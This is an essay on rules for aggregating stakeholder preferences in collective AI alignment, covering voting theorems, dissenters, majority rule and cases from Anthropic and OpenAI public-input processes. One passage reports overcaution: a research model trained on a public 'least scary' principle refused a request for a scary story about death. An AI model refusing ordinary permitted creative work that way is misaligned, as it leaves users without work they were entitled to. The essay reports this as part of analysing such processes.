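# Decision rules for aggregating stakeholder preferences in collective AI alignment

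## What is decided, by what steps, and who counts as a dissenter?

Collective AI alignment is the practice of asking a group of people how an AI system should behave, then using their answers to write the system's rules or to train it. The group may be a sample of the public or a pool of paid raters. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build the language models behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, have each tried it with about a thousand people. Everyone affected by a system's behaviour is a stakeholder, whether or not a researcher asks them. Stakeholders disagree, so the exercise needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning many people's preferences or votes into one result. Voting theorists have studied these rules since the eighteenth century, and political philosophers have argued for even longer about what a group owes the members who lose.

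The decision usually produces a document or a scoring model. An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, contains hard rules, which no user or outside developer can switch off, and defaults, which describe what the assistant does unless someone asks for something different (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The scoring model, called a reward model, is less visible. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a model on those choices to score any answer, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

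Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual way of building a reward model treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared correct answer. This is reasonable when raters check arithmetic but fails when they hold different values, and training then merges their judgments into one collective preference by a rule that nobody has stated. If a developer writes a constitution instead, somebody must still choose the principles and settle conflicts between them. A more capable model would not remove the difficulty either. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but cannot by itself determine which trade-offs between values a developer should make.

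### A panel of 100

Suppose that a developer convenes 100 people to decide what an assistant does by default when a user asks for one-sided political persuasion, say an essay for one side of a referendum. The panel has four options:

- A: write it.
- B: write it, with a note on the other side.
- C: give both sides only.
- D: decline.

The members fall into three camps, and everyone within a camp ranks the options in the same way.

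| Camp | People | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55 | A | B | C | D |
| Y | 35 | C | B | D | A |
| Z | 10 | D | C | B | A |

Developers already face versions of this question. Under one line of the Model Spec, the model should generally fulfil requests from anywhere on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI conceded in *Collective alignment* (2025) that readers could interpret this line in many ways. Anthropic objects to models that argue more persuasively for one side, saying they fail to respect the user's independence. Askell and colleagues want Claude, by default, not to share its own opinions on topics such as abortion, though it may discuss the general arguments. These positions don't determine which of the four options a developer should adopt. Neither does the table, because the result will depend on the rule.

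### The steps of a collective process

A view can gain or lose influence well before anyone counts votes, and also afterwards.

The organisers first choose the participants. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Both filters had practical reasons, but they also excluded stakeholders, since a chatbot can affect people who have never heard of it or who read only Portuguese. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) list other ways to choose participants, such as having stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to someone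 they trust. Under any of these methods, small children would need someone to speak for them.

The next step is framing the options. OpenAI asked people to rank four candidate answers to each prompt. Its researchers had picked the prompts and generated three of the four answers to span realistic opinions. A participant who wanted a fifth answer could say so in a written justification, but not in the ranking. Similarly, the panel of 100 could not have voted for option B if the developer had not thought of it.

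Splitting an option can affect the outcome as much as omitting one. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, in which 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. Someone then lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options, and its supporters split evenly, with 26% for each floor. If the option with the most first-place votes wins, the group now eats Indian food, even though nobody's preference between the two restaurants has changed.

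When participants can write their own proposals, someone moderates them. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful material, and few people would object to that. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because the model could not report anything. The technical reason is sound, but the statement also expresses a view about what an AI system owes to the law, and participants could not vote on it.

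The aggregation rule itself applies at the counting step, which also involves smaller decisions, such as how many proposals to accept. Huang and colleagues kept as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained so that they could compare the two; a longer list would have included less popular views. They also merged similar statements, because they thought people had probably repeated one another without reading everything already on the list, and that repetition should not give an idea more weight. The repetition could also be interpreted as a sign of how much people cared.

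Then the developer reviews the result. After its survey, OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers had a good reason not to follow the rankings mechanically. Participants had judged individual answers, and someone who finds one persuasive essay harmless may not have considered the effect of a campaign ordering a million of them, each aimed at a different voter. OpenAI named political persuasion at scale as one such concern. Still, the company made the final decision. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

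The last step is training. In Anthropic's method for constitutions, a model reads two answers alongside some of the principles and judges which answer fits them better, and those judgments become training data. Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles to the model, so a principle selected for the constitution could still be overridden by another in particular cases. They had no direct measure of how closely the trained model followed its constitution. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its production models do not fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training may lag behind the text.

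Huang and colleagues call choices like these "subjective decision points". A description of such a process that gives only the voting rule omits most of them.

### Four kinds of dissenter

A dissenter is a participant who rejects the result the process is about to adopt, so who the dissenters are depends on the result. If the panel is about to adopt A, the 45 people in camps Y and Z have reason to dissent, since they all rank it last. If it is about to adopt D, the likely dissenters are the majority, the 55 people in camp X.

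Discussions of dissent often run together four people who have little in common.

One dissenter belongs to a large minority. The 35 members of camp Y share a position and presumably the reasons for it. A process that treats their view as error around the majority's answer misdescribes the panel. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that a single moderate answer from a model can hide this pattern, in which people's judgments form several clusters based on incompatible values.

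The lone outlier holds a view far from nearly everyone else's. The panel of 100 has no such member, but a 101st who thought the assistant should write the essay and also send a copy to the opposing campaign would be one. Holding a view alone is not evidence that it is wrong. One reason Conitzer and colleagues give for consulting varied people is that it lowers the chance of missing something important, and the person who notices what the others missed will at first be an outlier.

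A third person is misinformed. Suppose a member of camp Z ranks D first only because she wrongly believes that the law forbids chatbots to write campaign material. If she would change her ranking on learning the truth, her ballot misstates what she wants. Neuman treats preferences as evidence for alignment and not as its final standard because they can rest on misinformation or prejudice, or can have adapted to oppressive conditions. It is hard to settle who gets to diagnose these problems. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether a power to correct people's mistakes could be used to remove inconvenient feedback, and they leave the question open.

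The last person acts in bad faith, reporting a preference he does not hold in order to change the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third a 3, so honest scores average 5. If the third rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to what he wants. Using the median, or middle score, would prevent this particular manipulation, because it stays at 6 either way. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. The rater in the example does dislike the answer and only exaggerates, whereas a saboteur has no interest in how the assistant behaves, and a process might well treat the two differently.

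A tally counts how many people hold a view, so organisers can use it to distinguish a large minority from an outlier, but not to determine whether a ballot rests on a false belief or a lie. Misinformed people may just as easily be in the majority. For example, some members of camp X may believe that persuasive essays never change a vote. An organiser who discards unusual ballots to try to remove error and malice will lose honest outliers and keep any mistakes that many voters share.

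### Weighting, exclusion and overriding

Organisers who want to do something about a view, beyond counting it like any other, have three different things open to them.

Weighting counts some people's views more than others'. This violates what voting theorists call anonymity, a standard democratic requirement that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues do not assume that AI development has to respect anonymity. Some raters have more experience than others. Some have copied their opinions from other people, so ten ballots may reflect fewer than ten independent judgments.

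Exclusion means leaving a person or a view out of the count. The screening question about generative AI excluded people, and the moderators' decision on reporting crime excluded a view. Giving someone a weight of zero has the same effect on the result as excluding them, but exclusion often happens so early that there is no record of what the person would have said.

Overriding applies where an objection might have stopped the decision. Suppose the panel had agreed to act only by unanimity, and the ten members of camp Z were holdouts who refused to accept anything except D. A chair who counts them, hears their reasons and declares another option adopted anyway has overridden them, not excluded them. She owes them a different sort of justification than she would owe people she had excluded, because she has heard the case she is rejecting.

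None of the three terms applies to someone who merely loses a vote. Under majority rule with equal votes, a member of camp Y has the same say as everyone else, even when A is adopted. Any complaint she has is about the rule. The three terms also don't fit OpenAI's decision to set aside changes that its participants' rankings had suggested, because the company was vetoing the panel as a whole.

### Arrow's theorem

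No aggregation rule is so plainly correct that it settles these questions. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for rankings of three or more options, the only rules that meet four modest-looking demands are dictatorships, in which the group's strict preferences always follow those of one fixed person. First, the rule must work whatever rankings people submit. Second, it must produce a complete ranking for the group, without cycles. Third, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Fourth, the group's order between two options must depend only on how people order those two, so where anyone ranks D cannot affect whether the group ranks B above C.

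The usual response is to relax the last demand. According to Conitzer and colleagues, avoiding dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes requires letting the order of two options depend partly on what people think of other options. Many rules then become available, and they give different results. Conitzer and colleagues show this with 23 voters and three options, called P, Q and R here to distinguish them from the panel's options.

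| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 4 | P, R, Q |
| 9 | Q, R, P |
| 4 | R, P, Q |
| 2 | R, Q, P |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three methods. Under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, R wins with 25 points to 24 for Q and 20 for P. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice. R has six first places and is eliminated; four of its ballots go to P and two to Q, and P wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle: P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. The method discards the narrowest of these victories, P's over Q, so Q wins.

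Arrow's theorem rules out the defence that a developer merely added up what people said. No rule is neutral in that sense, and whoever picks one also chooses how to treat those who disagree with the outcome. Neuman reaches a similar conclusion about the whole pipeline, arguing that selecting the raters and the principles carries a political philosophy even though it looks like engineering. The theorem does not make all rules equally good or collective choice meaningless, and it does not cover every kind of ballot. People who rate options from 0 to 10 supply more information than a ranking contains, but somebody must then decide whether one person's 7 means the same as another's.

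The panel of 100 is, in one respect, an easier case than the 23 voters. Its options run in a line from full compliance to refusal, and each camp likes an option less the further it lies from the camp's favourite in either direction, so head-to-head majorities cannot form a cycle. When two rules give the panel different answers, the reason is how much weight each rule gives to the 45 people who put A last, rather than a voting paradox.

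## What have AI value-setting processes done with people who disagreed?

In the public consultations that Anthropic and OpenAI have run since 2023, the organisers collected thousands of small judgments and mostly built on those that participants shared, rather than asking people to choose one of four options and adopting the winner. Disagreement therefore tended to drop out as the organisers selected material, and nobody had to answer the people who held the losing view.

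Four cases are documented well enough to compare. Anthropic ran one in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that connects public input to decisions about AI, and Huang and colleagues published the results. The Collective Dialogues team ran another with a grant from OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports the findings. OpenAI published its own survey about the Model Spec in 2025. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released a dataset of the reasons the survey's participants gave for preferring one answer to another.

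| Process | Participants | What the organisers counted | What dropped out | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, by Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | 38,252 votes on short statements | All but 275 of 1,127 statements at moderation, then those below a consensus cut-off | The researchers |
| Collective Dialogues, in the report by OpenAI | Members of the public, in deliberation sessions | Votes on policies for AI assistants | A small group's objection to any restriction | OpenAI, which the results did not bind |
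| Survey on the Model Spec, by OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of four answers to each prompt | Preferences that the crowd did not share, and some that it did | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| CoVal, by Hitzig and colleagues | The same pool as the survey | Ratings of criteria for a good answer | In the shorter version, all but about four criteria per prompt | Nobody, since it is research data |

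### Statements that divided the public

Anthropic's participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The sample resembled American adults in age, gender, income and geography, but not in its interest in AI. Participants had to report that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed that this filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest in AI than meeting both requirements, and people who disliked the technology enough to avoid the subject could not take part.

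Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so a typical participant voted on less than a sixth of the 275 statements that passed moderation. Agreement with any one statement is therefore an estimate based on the people who happened to see it.

The Collective Intelligence Project did the moderating alone, using criteria agreed beforehand with Anthropic. It removed, for example, a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI, which concerns access to a product and could not be enforced by training a model on a constitution. In their account of the project, Huang and colleagues concede that reasonable people can disagree with such decisions. They were less sure about removing duplicates. They write that keeping them would in one sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that they don't know whether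 they struck the right balance.

Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of each group that agree, so a score is high only when every group approves. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that both groups liked equally needed slightly more than 85% agreement in each to make the list. Because the cut-off was above the median, it excluded at least half of the statements that had passed moderation.

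The number 95 was chosen to match the length of Anthropic's constitution, not because of anything about disagreement. Matching that constitution made the two models comparable and lowered the risk that a training method developed for it would fail on a very different text. But it also meant that the length of a document curated by Anthropic's staff determined how much agreement the public's principles needed. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and having training draw on each according to its consensus score. A divisive statement would then have had a little influence instead of none.

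Two of the excluded statements contradict each other. One would have the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups. The researchers list them as "conflicting public statements", but they wrote both themselves, as part of a set of 21 seed statements that gave the first participants examples of proposals.

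The final list of 75 principles, in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, includes milder versions of both ideas. Principle 45 favours responses that encourage "the common good between humans", and principle 75 favours those that most respect human autonomy. No principle determines which takes priority when the two conflict, which was the question the groups had disagreed on.

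Huang and colleagues also tagged eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial, including proposals that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities' needs, protect even offensive speech, and support democracy. Only one of the eight, which opposed endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 principles.

Leaving contested principles out of the constitution treats the two groups evenly. But the model must still respond when users make requests that set individual freedom against collective welfare, even if the constitution offers no guidance. Because the researchers left trade-offs between principles to the model, its training determines how it handles a dispute that the participants could not settle.

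Huang and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of broad agreement. For each statement, they calculated a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share of votes that agree and the share that disagree. An even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, and they suggest that public participation in AI development could "transcend partisan divides". The median alone does not support this conclusion, because it describes a typical statement, and participants submitted many like "The AI should be honest". Enough of those will keep the median low however divided people are on the rest. The researchers also acknowledge that people who share a high-level principle may disagree about how to apply it.

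### What training on the public's principles changed

Anthropic trained one model with the public's constitution and another with the company's, and otherwise trained them the same way. Both were research models the size of Claude Instant, a size chosen partly to save computing costs. Claude itself relied at the time on the constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.

The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a benchmark for social stereotypes, including age, religion and disability. People who chatted with both models found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report an "only just statistically significant" advantage for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, whereas their earlier web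 account reported no significant difference.

The researchers also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people across the political spectrum. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Surprisingly, the model trained on public input matched every group less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the public's principles about impartiality.

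A principle can also affect users in ways that its supporters did not consider. Principle 52 favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other model wrote one. Nobody had asked the participants about scary stories, and those who agreed that an AI should not be scary may well have been thinking of a menacing chatbot and had no objection to ghost stories. The researchers picked prompts to bring out differences between the models, so this example cannot show how often such refusals happen.

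A statement could pass moderation and the consensus cut-off and still have little effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers used the same set of training prompts for both constitutions. Huang and colleagues call this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

### A small group that kept losing

A clearer example of people losing a vote comes from OpenAI's grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI systems. The Collective Dialogues team found that every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was always wrong to restrict AI assistants from answering certain questions. OpenAI reports that because the group was small, majority voting produced outcomes its members strongly disagreed with.

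The same team had designed its process to find policies with strong support across polarised groups, and it succeeded among Americans. Every guideline it generated, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. This is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the small group could still have lost, because up to 28% of each party could have rejected a guideline. Requiring agreement across parties protects a minority concentrated in one party, but does little for one spread thinly across all of them. Polis derives its groups from the votes, which might help such a minority become visible. But when the software sorts a thousand people into only two groups, a small faction can be absorbed into a larger one.

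Two other teams tried to keep more of the disagreement. Generative Social Choice developed a method that selects a few positions to show the range of opinion and some common ground. Inclusive.AI let participants show how strongly they felt by distributing tokens among statements. It found that people considered voting methods fairer and more democratic when the methods both recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. Tokens might have helped the small group in the Collective Dialogues sessions, whose members evidently cared a great deal, but the teams ran separate experiments.

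The grant teams also had trouble reaching likely dissenters. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how models behave. Most had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology. In discussions that the news organisation Rappler held in the Philippines, speech-recognition software transcribed Tagalog and other local languages poorly. If sceptics are less likely to take part, and some participants are harder to record, a high level of agreement partly reflects whose views were collected.

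A minority view can later become the majority view. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. In the Collective Dialogues process, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to the chosen policy as new issues arose and understanding improved. Such a clause gives people whose views did not prevail another chance, but only if someone reopens the policy.

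The results did not bind OpenAI, so participants who lost a vote were outvoted only on what to recommend. OpenAI's original announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI*, said the experiments were not intended to be binding for decisions, "at least for now". OpenAI made a similarly limited commitment to a June 2023 consultation in which 1,000 Americans ranked their priorities for making AI safe. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings.

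### Popular proposals that OpenAI turned down

For its 2025 survey, OpenAI recruited people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might disagree about the best answer. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec directly, so OpenAI compared their rankings with those of its Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around the limits of speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

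We can learn little about who disagreed from an average agreement of 80%. The average would be the same if everybody differed from the ranker a fifth of the time, or if four-fifths of people always agreed with it and a consistent minority never did. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec itself.

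OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher drafted changes after reviewing the participants' preferences, and a reasoning model checked whether their written explanations supported each change. In the other, a reasoning model drafted the changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the crowd's rankings. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect expressions of suicidal intent, but the automated method can handle far more participants.

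Neither method gave a minority much chance to influence the result. A change that pleases a few participants and annoys many will usually lower agreement with the crowd, so the automated method would discard it. OpenAI says the work is concerned with preferences "shared across the crowd". It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI's internal review could reject even a widely shared preference, and changes to higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed. Two secondary summaries describe proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, there was substantial support for letting the model produce more tailored political content, but the company kept its restrictions because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many participants also wanted the model to be able to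 write erotica for consenting adults. A software vendor's summary of OpenAI's study says that this matched the company's existing intentions, but that OpenAI deferred it pending more research and work on safeguards.

The vendor's summary also describes a change that OpenAI did adopt, which permits political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic or politician, unless it exploits the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. The revised wording would ordinarily permit a one-sided referendum essay for general readers, so it bears on the question put to the panel of 100.

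Tailored political content had enough support that the people who wanted it and lost were hardly outliers. Participants who opposed it got the result they wanted because OpenAI's reviewers shared their concern. The process had no rule that would have protected these opponents if the reviewers had disagreed with them.

OpenAI lists disagreement within the crowd among the study's limitations. It acknowledges that such disagreements reveal value trade-offs and cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", but leaves them to future research. It raises the possibility of defining several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective.

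### Keeping a record of the conflict

The CoVal dataset preserves much more of the disagreement. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). They could also write and rate their own. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable entries, such as a request to be neutral and also take a side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

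The researchers released this material in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For example, one prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, while under another it should use Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice. Both had positive average ratings. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria for each prompt, chosen to be compatible with one another, and includes neither of these two. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

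Deciding which criteria are compatible takes judgment too. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is hard to see how a model could do the second without taking a position on a disputed question. The core version doesn't show whether any participants rejected that criterion.

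The full version's scoring rule gives a lone outlier quite a lot of weight. When an answer meets a criterion, the rule adds the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with sixteen raters therefore gets twice the weight of a criterion with one. Participants did not see one another's written criteria, so only the author rated each one. If the author rates it 10, it adds 10 points, as much as a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average.

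Averaging ratings can hide disagreement in a divided group. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and another eight rate it −10, the average is zero, the same as if all sixteen were indifferent, and the criterion has no effect on the score. The conflict is visible only in the individual ratings.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, 685 from the original survey and 297 new. Each person ranked three answers to each prompt in a series. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more closely, putting 75% of pairs in the same order with the full version and 76% with the core. The researchers conclude that the core version preserves most of the information in the full one.

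That holds for predicting the crowd, but it is weak evidence that the core version preserves minority views. A small group has little influence on a combined ranking, so a score can omit the group's criteria without losing much accuracy. Comparing the two versions separately for each group of participants would be a better test. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results by subgroup, or under alternative weightings, when people are split. They add that a low score on a contested prompt does not necessarily mean the model is at fault, since there may be no single preference to match.

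## Should the majority decide?

Anthropic's researchers left out both statements that conflicted over individual liberty and the common good. They could have held a vote between the two and adopted the winner. Majority rule is the method most people would think of first, and there are good arguments for it.

### The case for majority rule

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

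- It gives a result, which may be a tie, whatever votes people cast.
- It ignores who cast which vote (anonymity).
- It favours neither option, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality).
- If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

Any other rule for two options breaks at least one of these conditions. A developer that changed its model's behaviour only when two-thirds of a panel agreed would break neutrality, because the rule would favour the model's existing behaviour. Giving experts two votes each would break anonymity. Either choice might be justified, but the developer would have to explain why the existing behaviour, or the experts, should have an advantage.

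With more than two options, the natural extension of majority rule is to pick the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Such an option may not exist, as with the 23 voters whose majority preferences formed a cycle. In the panel of 100, A is such an option because all 55 members of camp X rank it first, so it beats each of B, C and D by 55 to 45.

Political philosophers defend majority rule as a way of respecting people who disagree. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that people who have thought hard about justice still reach different conclusions, and need a common decision anyway. A majority vote gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with giving everyone else's the same weight. Losing the vote implies only that fewer people held a view, not that they reasoned badly. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that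 everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour their own interests, so people can see that a group treats them as equals only if they have an equal say. If the developer adopted B over A because its staff thought B wiser, members of camp X could reasonably ask why the staff's judgment counted for more than theirs.

A different argument is that majorities tend to be right. Under Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters err independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time if a coin toss settles ties.

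The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, since otherwise "right 70% of the time" has no meaning. One such question is whether one-sided essays change people's votes. But whether an assistant ought to write them depends partly on what people value, and a larger panel won't get closer to the truth about that unless there is a moral truth that people tend to recognise.

The voters must also be independent. If all 14 advisers took their opinion from the same newspaper, their votes would be worth little more than one. The same problem arises when the votes come from language models. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) shows that a majority vote over repeated runs of a model reduces independent errors but not errors that the runs share. The theorem also implies that if voters do worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. At 30% accuracy,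 the majority of 14 would be right only about 6% of the time.

These conditions probably don't hold for the panel. A hundred independent people who were each 70% accurate would usually split about 70 to 30. A 55–45 split suggests the members are less accurate than that, have influenced one another, or are not answering a factual question.

### What the losers can object to

A vote does not record how much people care. A wins in the panel although 45 people rank it last, while B is the second choice of 90 people and the last choice of nobody. If camp X only slightly prefers A to B and the others find A intolerable, replacing A with B would be a small loss for 55 people and a large gain for 45. But camp X might instead feel strongly that an assistant has no business adding notes to a user's essay. The rankings would be the same in both cases, so A would win by majority rule either way.

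Organisers could ask people how strongly they feel, but as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out, the answers are hard to compare between people and tempting to exaggerate. A majority vote doesn't record strength of feeling, but a defender of majority rule can accept that loss because nobody gains by misreporting in a vote between two options.

The persistent-minority objection is harder to answer. Suppose the panel decides nine more questions and the camps vote the same way each time. The 55 get what they want all ten times, and the other 45 never do. Everyone had an equal vote, but the results would have been the same if the 45 had not voted. Christiano himself treats persistent minorities as a limit on democracy's authority.

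AI systems make this problem worse because a developer applies the same rule many times. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes the worry as cumulative, since a fixed rule may repeatedly favor some viewpoints and override others. A panel that votes once on a default for political persuasion in effect decides how the system handles it in every later conversation where the default applies.

Some critics would bar the majority from deciding certain questions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that neither simple surveys nor weighted voting can justify curtailing fundamental rights. Waldron's answer to such arguments is that people also disagree about which rights there are and what they require, so somebody still has to decide, and he sees no reason to give that decision to a smaller group.

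The main reply to the other objections draws on the same thought. It is that any protection for a minority lets a smaller group overrule a larger one. If the panel disqualified any option that at least 40% of members ranked last, A would drop out, and 45 people would have blocked something that 55 wanted. Camp X would then have a complaint much like the one camps Y and Z had before, with more people behind it. Any large enough minority could also use this protection, including one that wants to preserve an unfair default.

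This reply is strong for a single decision but weaker for a series. If the same 55 people would otherwise win all ten votes, letting the other 45 have four of them still leaves the larger group with more. The smaller group overrules the larger one on those four questions, but the results over the whole series better match the sizes of the groups. Much of the disagreement is about whether equality should hold within each decision or across all of them. This question matters less where alliances shift, because someone who loses today but has a fair chance of winning next month has less to complain about than a member of a fixed minority. The teams that OpenAI funded did find that public opinion changed often.

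### Averaging does not give a minority its share

A developer might hope to avoid choosing between the groups by averaging their preferences. Researchers proposed this for self-driving cars, using data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyzed how averaging would affect a minority.

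The method describes each possible outcome by a list of numerical features, such as how many people die and how old they are. Each person has a preference vector, which is a matching list of weights for how much each feature matters to them. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives a score, and the person prefers the outcome with the higher score. The proposal was to average everyone's weights and have the car choose the outcome that scores highest under the averaged weights.

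Feffer and colleagues assume that there are two groups, that everyone in a group has the same preference vector, and that people report their vectors directly. All vectors have the same length, so only their direction matters. The possible outcomes vary evenly in all directions, so the angle between the two groups' vectors determines how often the groups disagree. They always agree at 0 degrees, disagree in half of all cases at 90 degrees, and always disagree at 180 degrees.

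If influence were proportional, a minority of 30% would win 30% of the disputed cases. Under averaging it wins fewer, even when everyone is honest. Applying the model to a 30% minority gives these figures:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

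Under averaging, the more a minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of their disputes it wins, so the method gives the least help to the people who most need a compromise.

Strategic reporting makes things worse, because the majority can offset whatever the minority reports by tilting its own report the other way until the average is exactly what the majority wants. The minority is too small to do the same. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group could do better by changing its own. No stable pair exists when the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed.

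Feffer and colleagues prove their results only for uniform groups, but they argue that the problems persist when preferences vary within groups, as they do in real groups. The strategic result also requires people to know the direction of the average and the size of each group, and few raters would know either. The result for honest reporting doesn't require this knowledge, so it should worry developers more. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested several rules on real responses from the Moral Machine and found signs that a single combined model of people's preferences was biased towards plurality and majority opinions.

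The obvious alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Adopting the preferences of one randomly chosen person also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of getting its way. But a single draw would settle every dispute in favour of one group, and Feffer and colleagues cite earlier economists who thought the method left too much to chance.

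### The Habermas Machine

Another approach is to look for wording that the majority and the minority can both accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that tries to do this. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It writes a joint statement for a small group, typically of five people, in these steps:

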